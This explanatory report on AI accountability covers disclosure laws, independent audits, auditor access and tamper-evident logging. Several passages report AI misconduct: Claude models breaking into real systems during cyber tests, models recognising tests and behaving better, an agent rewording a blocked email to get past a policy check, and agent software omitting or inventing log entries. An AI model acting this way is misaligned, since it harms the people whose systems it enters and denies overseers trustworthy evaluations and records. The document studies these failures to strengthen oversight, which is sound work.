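The best evidence on how people respond to a duty to declare comes from hiring. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen applicants. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion.

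In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found audit reports for fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, 18 in total, and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one but decided that it fell outside the definition because a recruiter made the final choice, and some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers named "null compliance". The students may also have missed some documents, but summaries they couldn't find would be of little use to applicants.

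The city learned little more from its own enforcement. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews.

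The 17 cases are potential violations from a small sample of 32 companies, but the gap between one and 17 suggests that more careful review would have found many more. It would have helped less with employers that published nothing. According to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

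### Who decides whether a system is covered

Employers in New York decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and that determines whether the city finds out about them. All the schemes for private companies share this problem to some degree. A Chinese company has to judge whether its service could influence public opinion. A Californian developer adds up its own training computation, although officials can at least check that figure against cloud bills.

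Under the EU's AI Act, a provider may conclude that a system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The system must pose no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human's assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. A company selling software that sorts job applications might be tempted to call the sorting "preparatory" in order to claim it.

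The Act requires providers to register exempt systems too. The European Commission tried to abolish that requirement. In *Omnibus VII* (2026), a presentation to member states in January, it argued that providers would still have to document their reasoning. Europe's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, recommended keeping registration, and critics feared a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The final law kept the requirement but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the countries where they sell it. They still have to name the condition they rely on, and national authorities can request the full assessment. A journalist will be able to find the hiring tools whose providers claim an exemption, but not the providers' arguments for it.

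Defenders of self-declaration reply that a false statement creates liability and a record. This argument has some merit. An inspector can compare the entry for a "preparatory" hiring tool with the company's advertising. The Act lets authorities use the database to choose which systems to check, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission even listed among the benefits of abolishing registration that companies with exempt systems could no longer be held accountable for failing to register.

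But liability deters companies only if authorities are likely to catch offenders. The Commission's staff paper puts the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at up to about €10,000 for a company with normal business procedures. If the fine for hiding a system were €1 million and authorities caught one offender in 200, the expected fine would be €5,000, and hiding would be cheaper on average. Complying would be cheaper only if authorities caught more than one in 100. A given fine also deters a large company less. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for developers in its largest category. Vague criteria weaken liability further, because a company can plausibly claim that it misjudged in good faith.

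The reply is also weaker against missing entries than against false ones, and missing entries are easier to detect under the EU's rule than under New York's. Once the EU database is running, an inspector who finds a new hiring tool on sale can look it up in minutes. If it isn't there, the provider has probably broken the rules, whether or not the tool is high-risk. An inspector in New York who finds no audit on an employer's website must first prove that the employer uses a tool the law covers.

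New York could copy the EU by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses automated screening and, if it claims its tool is exempt, to explain why. This would create paperwork for many companies that don't use such tools, and some that do would lie. But the city would have signed statements from the 373 employers for which the students found nothing, and it could prove some of them false by checking software vendors' customer lists.

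## What an independent audit can establish

Registers contain what companies choose to declare, so an authority may want an outside auditor to check them. People use the word "audit" loosely for model evaluations, certification and monitoring, which support different conclusions.

A *model evaluation* measures what a model does under test conditions and doesn't need a pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).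 That is 21 per cent, although with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. An auditor could use this result as evidence, but would also need a criterion, such as a rule against releasing a model that does this, and would have to check how the model behaves with those safeguards on.

A *certification* is a statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, usually for a fixed period. It is normally based on an audit, but a buyer who sees only the certificate doesn't see the auditor's reservations. Monitoring continues between audits, so it can catch faults that begin after an audit ends.

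### Three clean results at one hospital

An auditor can examine an organisation's procedures, a model, or a particular use of a system. Suppose the hypothetical hospital has a written policy on AI, trains its doctors, and requires a doctor to approve every summary that the assistant produces. An auditor of procedures might check the training records and a sample of approvals and find everything in order, but the summaries may still be wrong. If doctors approve each one after four seconds, they will miss most of the errors even though every approval is on file.

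An auditor of the model tests it on 3,000 invented patient records and finds that it omits an allergy in only two summaries. But the hospital's older allergy notes are scanned images, and the software firm's product sends only typed text to the model, so the assistant omits every allergy in those notes.

Someone would have to audit the use to find this fault, for instance by comparing a few hundred real summaries with the full records. If the firm fixes the fault and a second comparison finds no problems, that result covers summaries at this hospital, with its records and the current version of the software. It doesn't cover a neighbouring hospital that stores its notes differently, or doctors who start asking the assistant which patient to see first. It also doesn't show whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the hospital's doctors haven't made that kind of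 request.

### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. A California legislative committee added mandatory audits to SB 53 in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported, but the final law left them out. Illinois's bill, SB 315, passed in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it.

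The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of "large frontier developers", not of hospitals or small software firms. It defines these developers by the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's law. They must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

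Law firms disagree about what the auditor has to check. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Illinois Act, and so does the firm Cooley. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of one section, which matches the Act's text. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about any of this. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would check whether the developer follows its own procedures for handling incidents but doesn't have to check whether it told the state about them. Oddly, the Act sets a stricter test for federal law, which a developer may follow instead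 of the Illinois one only if the federal audits also cover incident reporting.

Developers also write the framework that the auditor holds them to. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its model weights, but the Act doesn't set a level of risk that the company must stay below. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, made this objection to the Californian law, under which a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. If a developer promises little and does it, the auditor has to report that it complied. The "detailed assessment" of internal controls that the Act also requires may reveal more, because a company can comply for a year by luck even if nobody senior is responsible for compliance.

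The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model, so an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether checking compliance requires trying the safeguards or only reading the records. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report has to describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed, so a reader should be able to tell whether the auditor tested anything.

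Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't require the developer to change auditors periodically or to get the state's approval for its choice, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But DLA Piper points out that the Act gives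 no state body an explicit right to see the full version. Unless officials obtain it, they will see only what the developer publishes. The legislators evidently thought officials might obtain it, since the Act exempts full versions in their possession from freedom-of-information requests.

The Act also doesn't provide for auditors to report serious findings directly to the state, and developers may impose confidentiality terms. A 2025 version of a California bill would have let auditors disclose a client's information in response to a regulator's official inquiry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*.

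A clean Illinois audit of the developer behind the hospital's assistant would be of little use to a health regulator. The only constraints on the model it would cover are those meant to prevent large-scale catastrophes. It would not cover missing allergies or show which hospitals use the model.

### Finding qualified auditors

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accountants but not for AI safety specialists. It also requires experience working with experts on the safety of frontier models, of whom there are few.

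Many of them know one another and move between the parties. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. This is normal in a small field and doesn't show that anyone was biased. But a ban on financial interests would not exclude an auditor who hopes to work for the client next year. Illinois does at least require the audit report to list the conflicts of interest of the people involved.

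California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the companies that would do the auditing. As recently as June, the plan was for a commission of industry experts, academics and officials to write the standards. The state will be able to identify auditors from the register, but registration will be little evidence of their competence until the standards exist.

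Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license these organisations and to recommend legislation, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will also write their own minimum internal standards for their safety controls, and they have until 31 January 2027 to put these in place. An auditor who starts on time could therefore spend the first month without the standards to audit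 against.

On 7 December, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a more demanding bill, AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), which would place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) defines these as developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. This would include a start-up that spends this much but has no sales yet, which Illinois's revenue test would miss.

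If the state assigns the evaluators, a developer can't choose a lenient one. Evaluators who work at the company every day would also see much more than those who visit once a year, although their work would be closer to monitoring than to auditing. One risk is that they come to share the outlook of the managers they work with for years. Critics have long worried about this with the examiners that US bank supervisors station inside the largest banks.

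Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. According to DLA Piper, the draft would also have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December.

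### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

An auditor's conclusions are limited by the auditor's access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for this. In most outside audits of leading models at the time, the auditor only sent prompts and read the answers.

One dangerous answer is enough to prove that a system has a fault, but a test that finds none is much weaker evidence that the system has no fault. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 prompts and gets no dangerous answer. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But if hospitals send a million requests a month, a rate just under that would still mean almost 1,000 dangerous answers a month.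 The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for weeks for the one phrase that defeats a safeguard.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, and so find weaknesses that random prompts would miss. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further. If a few hundred examples bring back an ability that the model had seemed to lack, the developer had suppressed the ability without removing it, which matters a great deal if someone might steal the weights. Such tests can support the stronger claim that a capable attacker tried hard and failed. They still can't prove that a model has no hidden flaw, because researchers understand only part of what happens inside these models.

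Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access to mean access to documents and other information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. Records and interviews with staff let an auditor judge whether the developer followed its procedures and whether its public account leaves out anything important. They can also help the auditor decide what to test. An auditor who reads in an internal memo that a filter fails on long documents, for example, can start by testing it on those. But the company decides what to write down, and an auditor can only request a memo they suspect exists.

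The case against relying on queries has become stronger since 2024, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. An auditor who sees only the answers can't easily tell whether a model usually behaves well or is doing so because it has recognised the test. Access to the model's inner workings helps somewhat, because researchers can look there for signs of this recognition.

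Agents leave long transcripts of what they did, which has also made developers' own records more valuable. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth break-in from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious.

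Querying would not have revealed the January break-in, because the evidence was in a file. Anthropic found the file before METR had reviewed anything, because it had to prepare for an outside auditor. The episode also shows how much an auditor depends on the company's knowledge of its own records. If Anthropic had not noticed the missing set, METR might not have known to ask for it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

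METR's work for Anthropic shows what a review can achieve with different amounts of access. Anthropic's August report argued that its models, as of 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe. One part concerned *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument had eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment had gone unnoticed.

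In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. They were therefore checking Anthropic's reasoning and the evidence it had chosen to write up. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after receiving Anthropic's comments.

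METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models. This reassurance is fragile because developers are trying to make their models more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

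Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led METR to conclude that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public still can't judge these examples, but it now knows that they lowered METR's assessment of the monitoring, which is about as much as it can learn from a confidential review.

In November METR published a second review, of the section on AI that automates AI research. METR had much better access this time. According to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and say whether they mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought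 the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for this risk.

In these reviews, METR assessed whether Anthropic's conclusions were true, and could say that it didn't know. In the audits that Illinois will require, an auditor will check whether a developer complied with a section of a law. A developer could pass that audit with a risk assessment that METR would call inadequate, or fail it by publishing a sound one late.

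### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who interview staff need them to feel free to talk. Whether they do came into question on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Earlier that year, METR had worked with OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four companies.

The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating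 with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce such a policy more strictly against critics than against others. An outsider can't tell which happened here without knowing what the three disclosed and what the policy said. Either way, OpenAI employees now have a reason to check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions.

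Laws could reduce that fear by protecting people who talk to auditors. The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention disclosures to the auditor.

### The analogy with financial auditing

Supporters of AI audits often compare them to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed after the fraud came out. The Coalition argues that auditors have good reason to be careful because they risk their reputation every time they sign off on an audit.

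Andersen had that reason too, and it still signed off on Enron's accounts. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have put both payments at risk. In 2002 Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Congress also barred auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board, and required the partner in charge to rotate every five years. Companies still pay for their own audits. Illinois has adopted that payment arrangement and the ban on financial interests, but none of the safeguards added after Enron.

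The criteria are also weaker than those in financial audits. An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules written by others, so an investor can compare two companies' profits. But two AI developers can each comply fully with their own frameworks and run very different risks. SB 813's working groups might eventually produce common standards. One model for enforcing them is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* compared an earlier version of the bill to this arrangement, but warned that independent evaluators bring their own risks.

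Investors can sue an auditor who certified false accounts in the documents for a share offering, and the oversight board can bar a firm from auditing listed companies. The Illinois Act requires the lead auditor to sign the report, but its fines for a missing audit or a false statement apply to the developer, and it doesn't let members of the public sue over violations. An AI auditor who misses something obvious might still face a lawsuit under general law. The client is the most likely to sue, but may have been happy with the result.

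Liability also affects what companies want from an audit. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in court, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the process. Authorities, however, want audits precisely because the reports can guide them. Levi and colleagues suggest developers try a voluntary audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems early. This could improve safety, but it would also let a company learn which auditors are strict before it has to publish anything.

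The analogy with financial audits is weakest on timing, because a model can be out of date before its audit is finished, whereas nothing that happens after 31 December 2025 changes what a company earned that year. METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after the date that Anthropic's report described, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. METR had a similar problem in the spring, when it published two versions of an earlier review because it expected Anthropic to change the report under review.

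Some facts about a developer are stable enough to audit. A company's chain of responsibility may stay the same for years, and its past computing bills don't change. Another Californian bill from 7 December, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and would require independent verification of the figures. Of all these proposals, it is the closest to a financial audit, because the auditor would be adding up records of past activity. People would still argue over the categories, since a developer could describe much ordinary research as safety work.

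A law can require audits of a model when it changes instead of on a fixed schedule. Cooley reports that Vietnam requires high-risk AI systems to undergo assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. This suits a medical device whose software changes once a year, but if a developer alters its model every few weeks, auditors will fall behind unless most of those changes count as insignificant.

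## What audit tools have to do

An auditor at the hypothetical hospital can't read every summary or watch every doctor, so the result depends heavily on software, records and agreed methods. The job has seven parts, roughly in the order in which an auditor meets them:

1. Find every AI system in scope.
2. Fix the exact version of each one.
3. Obtain the logs.
4. Establish that the logs are complete and unaltered.
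5. Test the system.
6. Protect the secrets of patients and companies.
7. Report the work so that another auditor can repeat it.

### A survey of 390 tools

The most thorough inventory of AI audit tools predates the current wave of AI agents. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) sorted 390 tools by purpose, counting anything an auditor might use, from software to checklists. They also interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations who audit AI or build audit tools.

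About 190 of the tools helped auditors choose standards to audit against, and about 120 measured a model's performance. Only about 45 helped people find harms or systems worth auditing, about a dozen gave auditors controlled access to a company's data or models, and two helped auditors present their results. The largest group was less useful than its size suggests, because it included 75 statements of principle and only 8 per cent of its tools came with any code or data.

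In interviews, auditors said they often had to write their own programs to collect data from websites, and that the programs kept breaking. A government auditor said that 90 per cent of the work was understanding what the tables and columns meant and how to join them, yet the survey found no tool for cleaning or managing audit data. Several auditors feared legal trouble if they collected data without a company's permission. In 2021 Facebook had disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data from volunteers.

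The researchers searched in English and found many of their interviewees through their own contacts, so the survey covers little auditing outside North America and Europe. Much of what people have built since then concerns logs and tests, with less attention given to finding systems and publishing results.

### Finding the systems and fixing their versions

To find the hospital's AI systems, an auditor can read contracts and invoices, ask staff, and use security software that lists the AI services the hospital's computers connect to. That software misses doctors' own phones. It also misses AI features inside products the hospital bought for other reasons, such as the predictive keyboard mentioned earlier.

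A component list, which is a machine-readable inventory of the parts of a software product, can reveal some of those features. Two open formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. If every supplier provided a list, the auditor could search all of them for a faulty model in minutes. But suppliers write their own lists, and the auditor has few ways to discover a model that a supplier leaves out and runs on its own servers.

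Next, the auditor has to establish exactly which version of each system is in use. For an open-weight model, the auditor can compute a *hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. If the hash matches that of the developer's published file, the files are the same. Since 2025, an open standard for signing models has also let developers attach a signature that anyone can check. For a closed model, the auditor has to rely on the developer's version label, perhaps supported by the tests described earlier for identifying which model a service runs.

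A system's version depends on more than its model, because the firm's instructions, the index the assistant searches, the filters and the list of permitted tools can each change while the model stays the same. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends comparing the identifiers in an agent's logs with the documents in force at the time, including the versions of its tools and approval steps. Official templates don't yet cover all of these parts. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft on AI documentation, but it covers only models and datasets and leaves whole systems to future work, so an auditor has no standard place to look for the version of the hospital's name filter.

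### What a log entry has to contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical case, much like the hospital's, that shows why logs need planning. A health system's assistant drafts notes after patients' visits. Months later, the safety office notices that many patients with abnormal test results had late follow-ups. Investigators need to know which version and template produced each note, and how often doctors accepted drafts almost unchanged. In many organisations, those details are scattered across suppliers' documents, configuration files and emails. As a proof of concept, the researchers have published a small software library that writes such events to one file, including people's decisions, such as who approved a new version and on what conditions.

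A log entry for each use of the assistant needs at least eight facts. The invented entry below is from a night when the firm's software switched to the cheaper model. The last column lists records outside the firm's control that an auditor could compare with the entry.

| Field | Entry | Outside record |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2027, 02:14:07 | Hospital network log |
| Operator | The hospital, ward 6, doctor 4471 | Hospital sign-in system |
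| Model version | Fallback model, release of 12 January | Usage records of that model's supplier |
| Configuration | Instructions version 14, search index of 8 March, name filter version 3 | None |
| Purpose | Summary for a discharge letter | None |
| Tools used | Opened record 88213, drafted an order for a potassium test | Patient record and laboratory systems |
| Safeguard triggered | Name filter removed four names | None |
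| Human approval | Doctor 4471, at 02:14:11 | Patient record system |

This one entry shows both the forbidden switch and an approval that took four seconds. The purpose is the least reliable field, because the doctor picks it from a menu or the software guesses it from the request.

The tools field has to include the details that determine an action's effect, such as which test was ordered and for which patient. Zhao found that a current internet standards draft for agents lists seven minimum fields for audit records but doesn't require these details. A reference number that appears in both the audit entry and the laboratory's copy of the order would let an auditor match them. The summary can stay in a separate store with stricter access, as long as the entry contains the summary's fingerprint.

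Audit tools also have to log failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approved email, an auditor can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful attempt to get around the policy.

### Chaining the entries together

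An auditor who has the log needs to know whether anyone has changed it. The usual method is to make each entry include the fingerprint of the one before:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(fingerprint of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Suppose the fingerprint of entry 1 is 7f3a. Entry 2 contains 7f3a, and its own fingerprint is c219. Entry 3 contains c219. If someone at the firm later changes the model named in entry 2, the fingerprint of that entry becomes e840, but entry 3 still contains c219. A program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Real fingerprints are typically 64 characters long, and there is no publicly known practical way to alter an entry without changing its fingerprint.

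The firm could still change entry 2 and then recalculate every later fingerprint, which takes a computer very little time. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, therefore recommends storing the latest fingerprint outside the operator's control. For example, the firm could send it to the regulator every midnight. If the firm later changed an entry from before midnight, the recalculated fingerprint would no longer match the regulator's copy. The regulator would receive only 64 characters each night, and no patient data.

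Privacy law can require an operator to delete a patient's data, which would break a chain calculated from that data. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead. The operator can erase the content and keep the fingerprint, and the chain still passes the check. Short, predictable data could still be guessed from its fingerprint, unless the operator mixed in a secret random number when computing it. For example, someone who suspects that an erased field contained one of 500 patients' names could compute the fingerprints of all 500 and look for a match.

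### Events that nobody logged

Even an intact chain of records can't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event will.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the software that runs an agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its record. They made one such program falsify its record as it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs because the program had chained the false entries correctly. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a popular coding agent, saved records with missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because it discarded certain replies from the model without recording them.

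Careful reading was little help in finding altered records. The researchers changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify them. Two models each flagged 49 per cent of the altered records, but one also flagged 5 per cent of the unaltered records and the other 20 per cent. A third model flagged 85 per cent of the altered records and 42 per cent of the unaltered ones. At least two of three human readers flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones.

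Zhao proves that better log-reading software can't solve the problem of actions left out of the log. Suppose the hospital's assistant orders and logs two blood tests, both with a doctor's approval. In a second case, it also orders a third test without approval and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases.

To check an AI agent's record of its own actions, an auditor needs a second record that was kept independently. Dai and colleagues kept one by logging everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and the processes that the software started. They then compared the two records to find entries that were missing from the agent's record or invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.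 The test used coding tasks of at most seven minutes on machines they controlled, so the comparison would probably be less reliable in a hospital. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The hospital's auditor could compare records that already exist. Suppose the firm's log lists 200,000 requests in March as answered by the contracted model, but the developer billed the firm for only 194,000. Some other model probably answered the remaining 6,000. Since the developer can't tell the firm's customers apart, the auditor would learn that the firm had probably switched models, but not for which customers.

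### How many records to read

Software can check the model field in every log entry, so an auditor doesn't need to sample entries to find the forbidden model switches that the firm logged. Sampling is for questions that need judgement, such as whether a summary leaves out an allergy.

The calculation is the one used earlier for 3,000 test prompts, turned round to give the sample size. If a share *p* of the records is bad, *n* random records are all fine with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one bad record, this must be no more than 0.05:

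n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of bad records | Random records needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 50,000 hours |

Dividing three by the share of summaries that contain a fault gives roughly the number an auditor has to check to be likely to find one. One auditor can check the 300 summaries needed for a fault in one in 100 within two weeks, but would need almost 30 working years to check the 300,000 needed for a fault in one in 100,000. Sampling therefore suits common failures, but to find rare and serious ones, an auditor has to use complaints, incident reports, or software that searches every record.

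The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad record. If a reviewer overlooks half of them, the share that can be detected falls from 1 to 0.5 per cent and the sample has to double, to 598. The formula also assumes a very large pool. The European university hospital described earlier had 14,910 conversations in five months, fewer than the sample needed to find a fault that occurs in one in 10,000, so an auditor looking for a fault that rare would read them all.

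The auditor also has to choose the records at random. Concentrating on suspicious ones, such as summaries that a doctor approved in under five seconds, will usually find more faults per hour, but the share of faults among them is a poor guide to the share among all summaries. An auditor with time for 600 records could draw 299 at random and fill the rest with suspicious ones, as long as the report gives the two results separately.

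### Testing the system

Logs show what happened, but an auditor may also want to know what would happen in situations that haven't arisen yet. Free tools for testing this have improved since the survey. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, which lets a tester write a test once and run it on many models. Anthropic's Petri, released in 2025, has one AI model hold trial conversations with another and a third score the results. These tools mostly test models, and how deeply they can test depends on the auditor's access. For the hospital, the auditor would do better to add invented patients, some with scanned allergy notes, to a copy of the record system and run the firm's whole product on them.

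A test score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, which uses 1,187 agent configurations from six sources to measure how well a method spots agents that have more permissions than they need. The score runs from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower it. A set of rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654 overall, not much better than the 0.601 scored by flagging every agent. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source. On one source, a method that looked only at the order of the permissions scored a perfect 1 because of the way the source's makers had built the data. An auditor who is offered a single score should ask for the results by source and for the score of the simplest possible method.

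### Checking a fact without seeing the secrets

A hospital that uses an AI model can't give patient records to every auditor, and the model's developer won't hand over the weights. An auditor can sometimes check a fact without seeing either.

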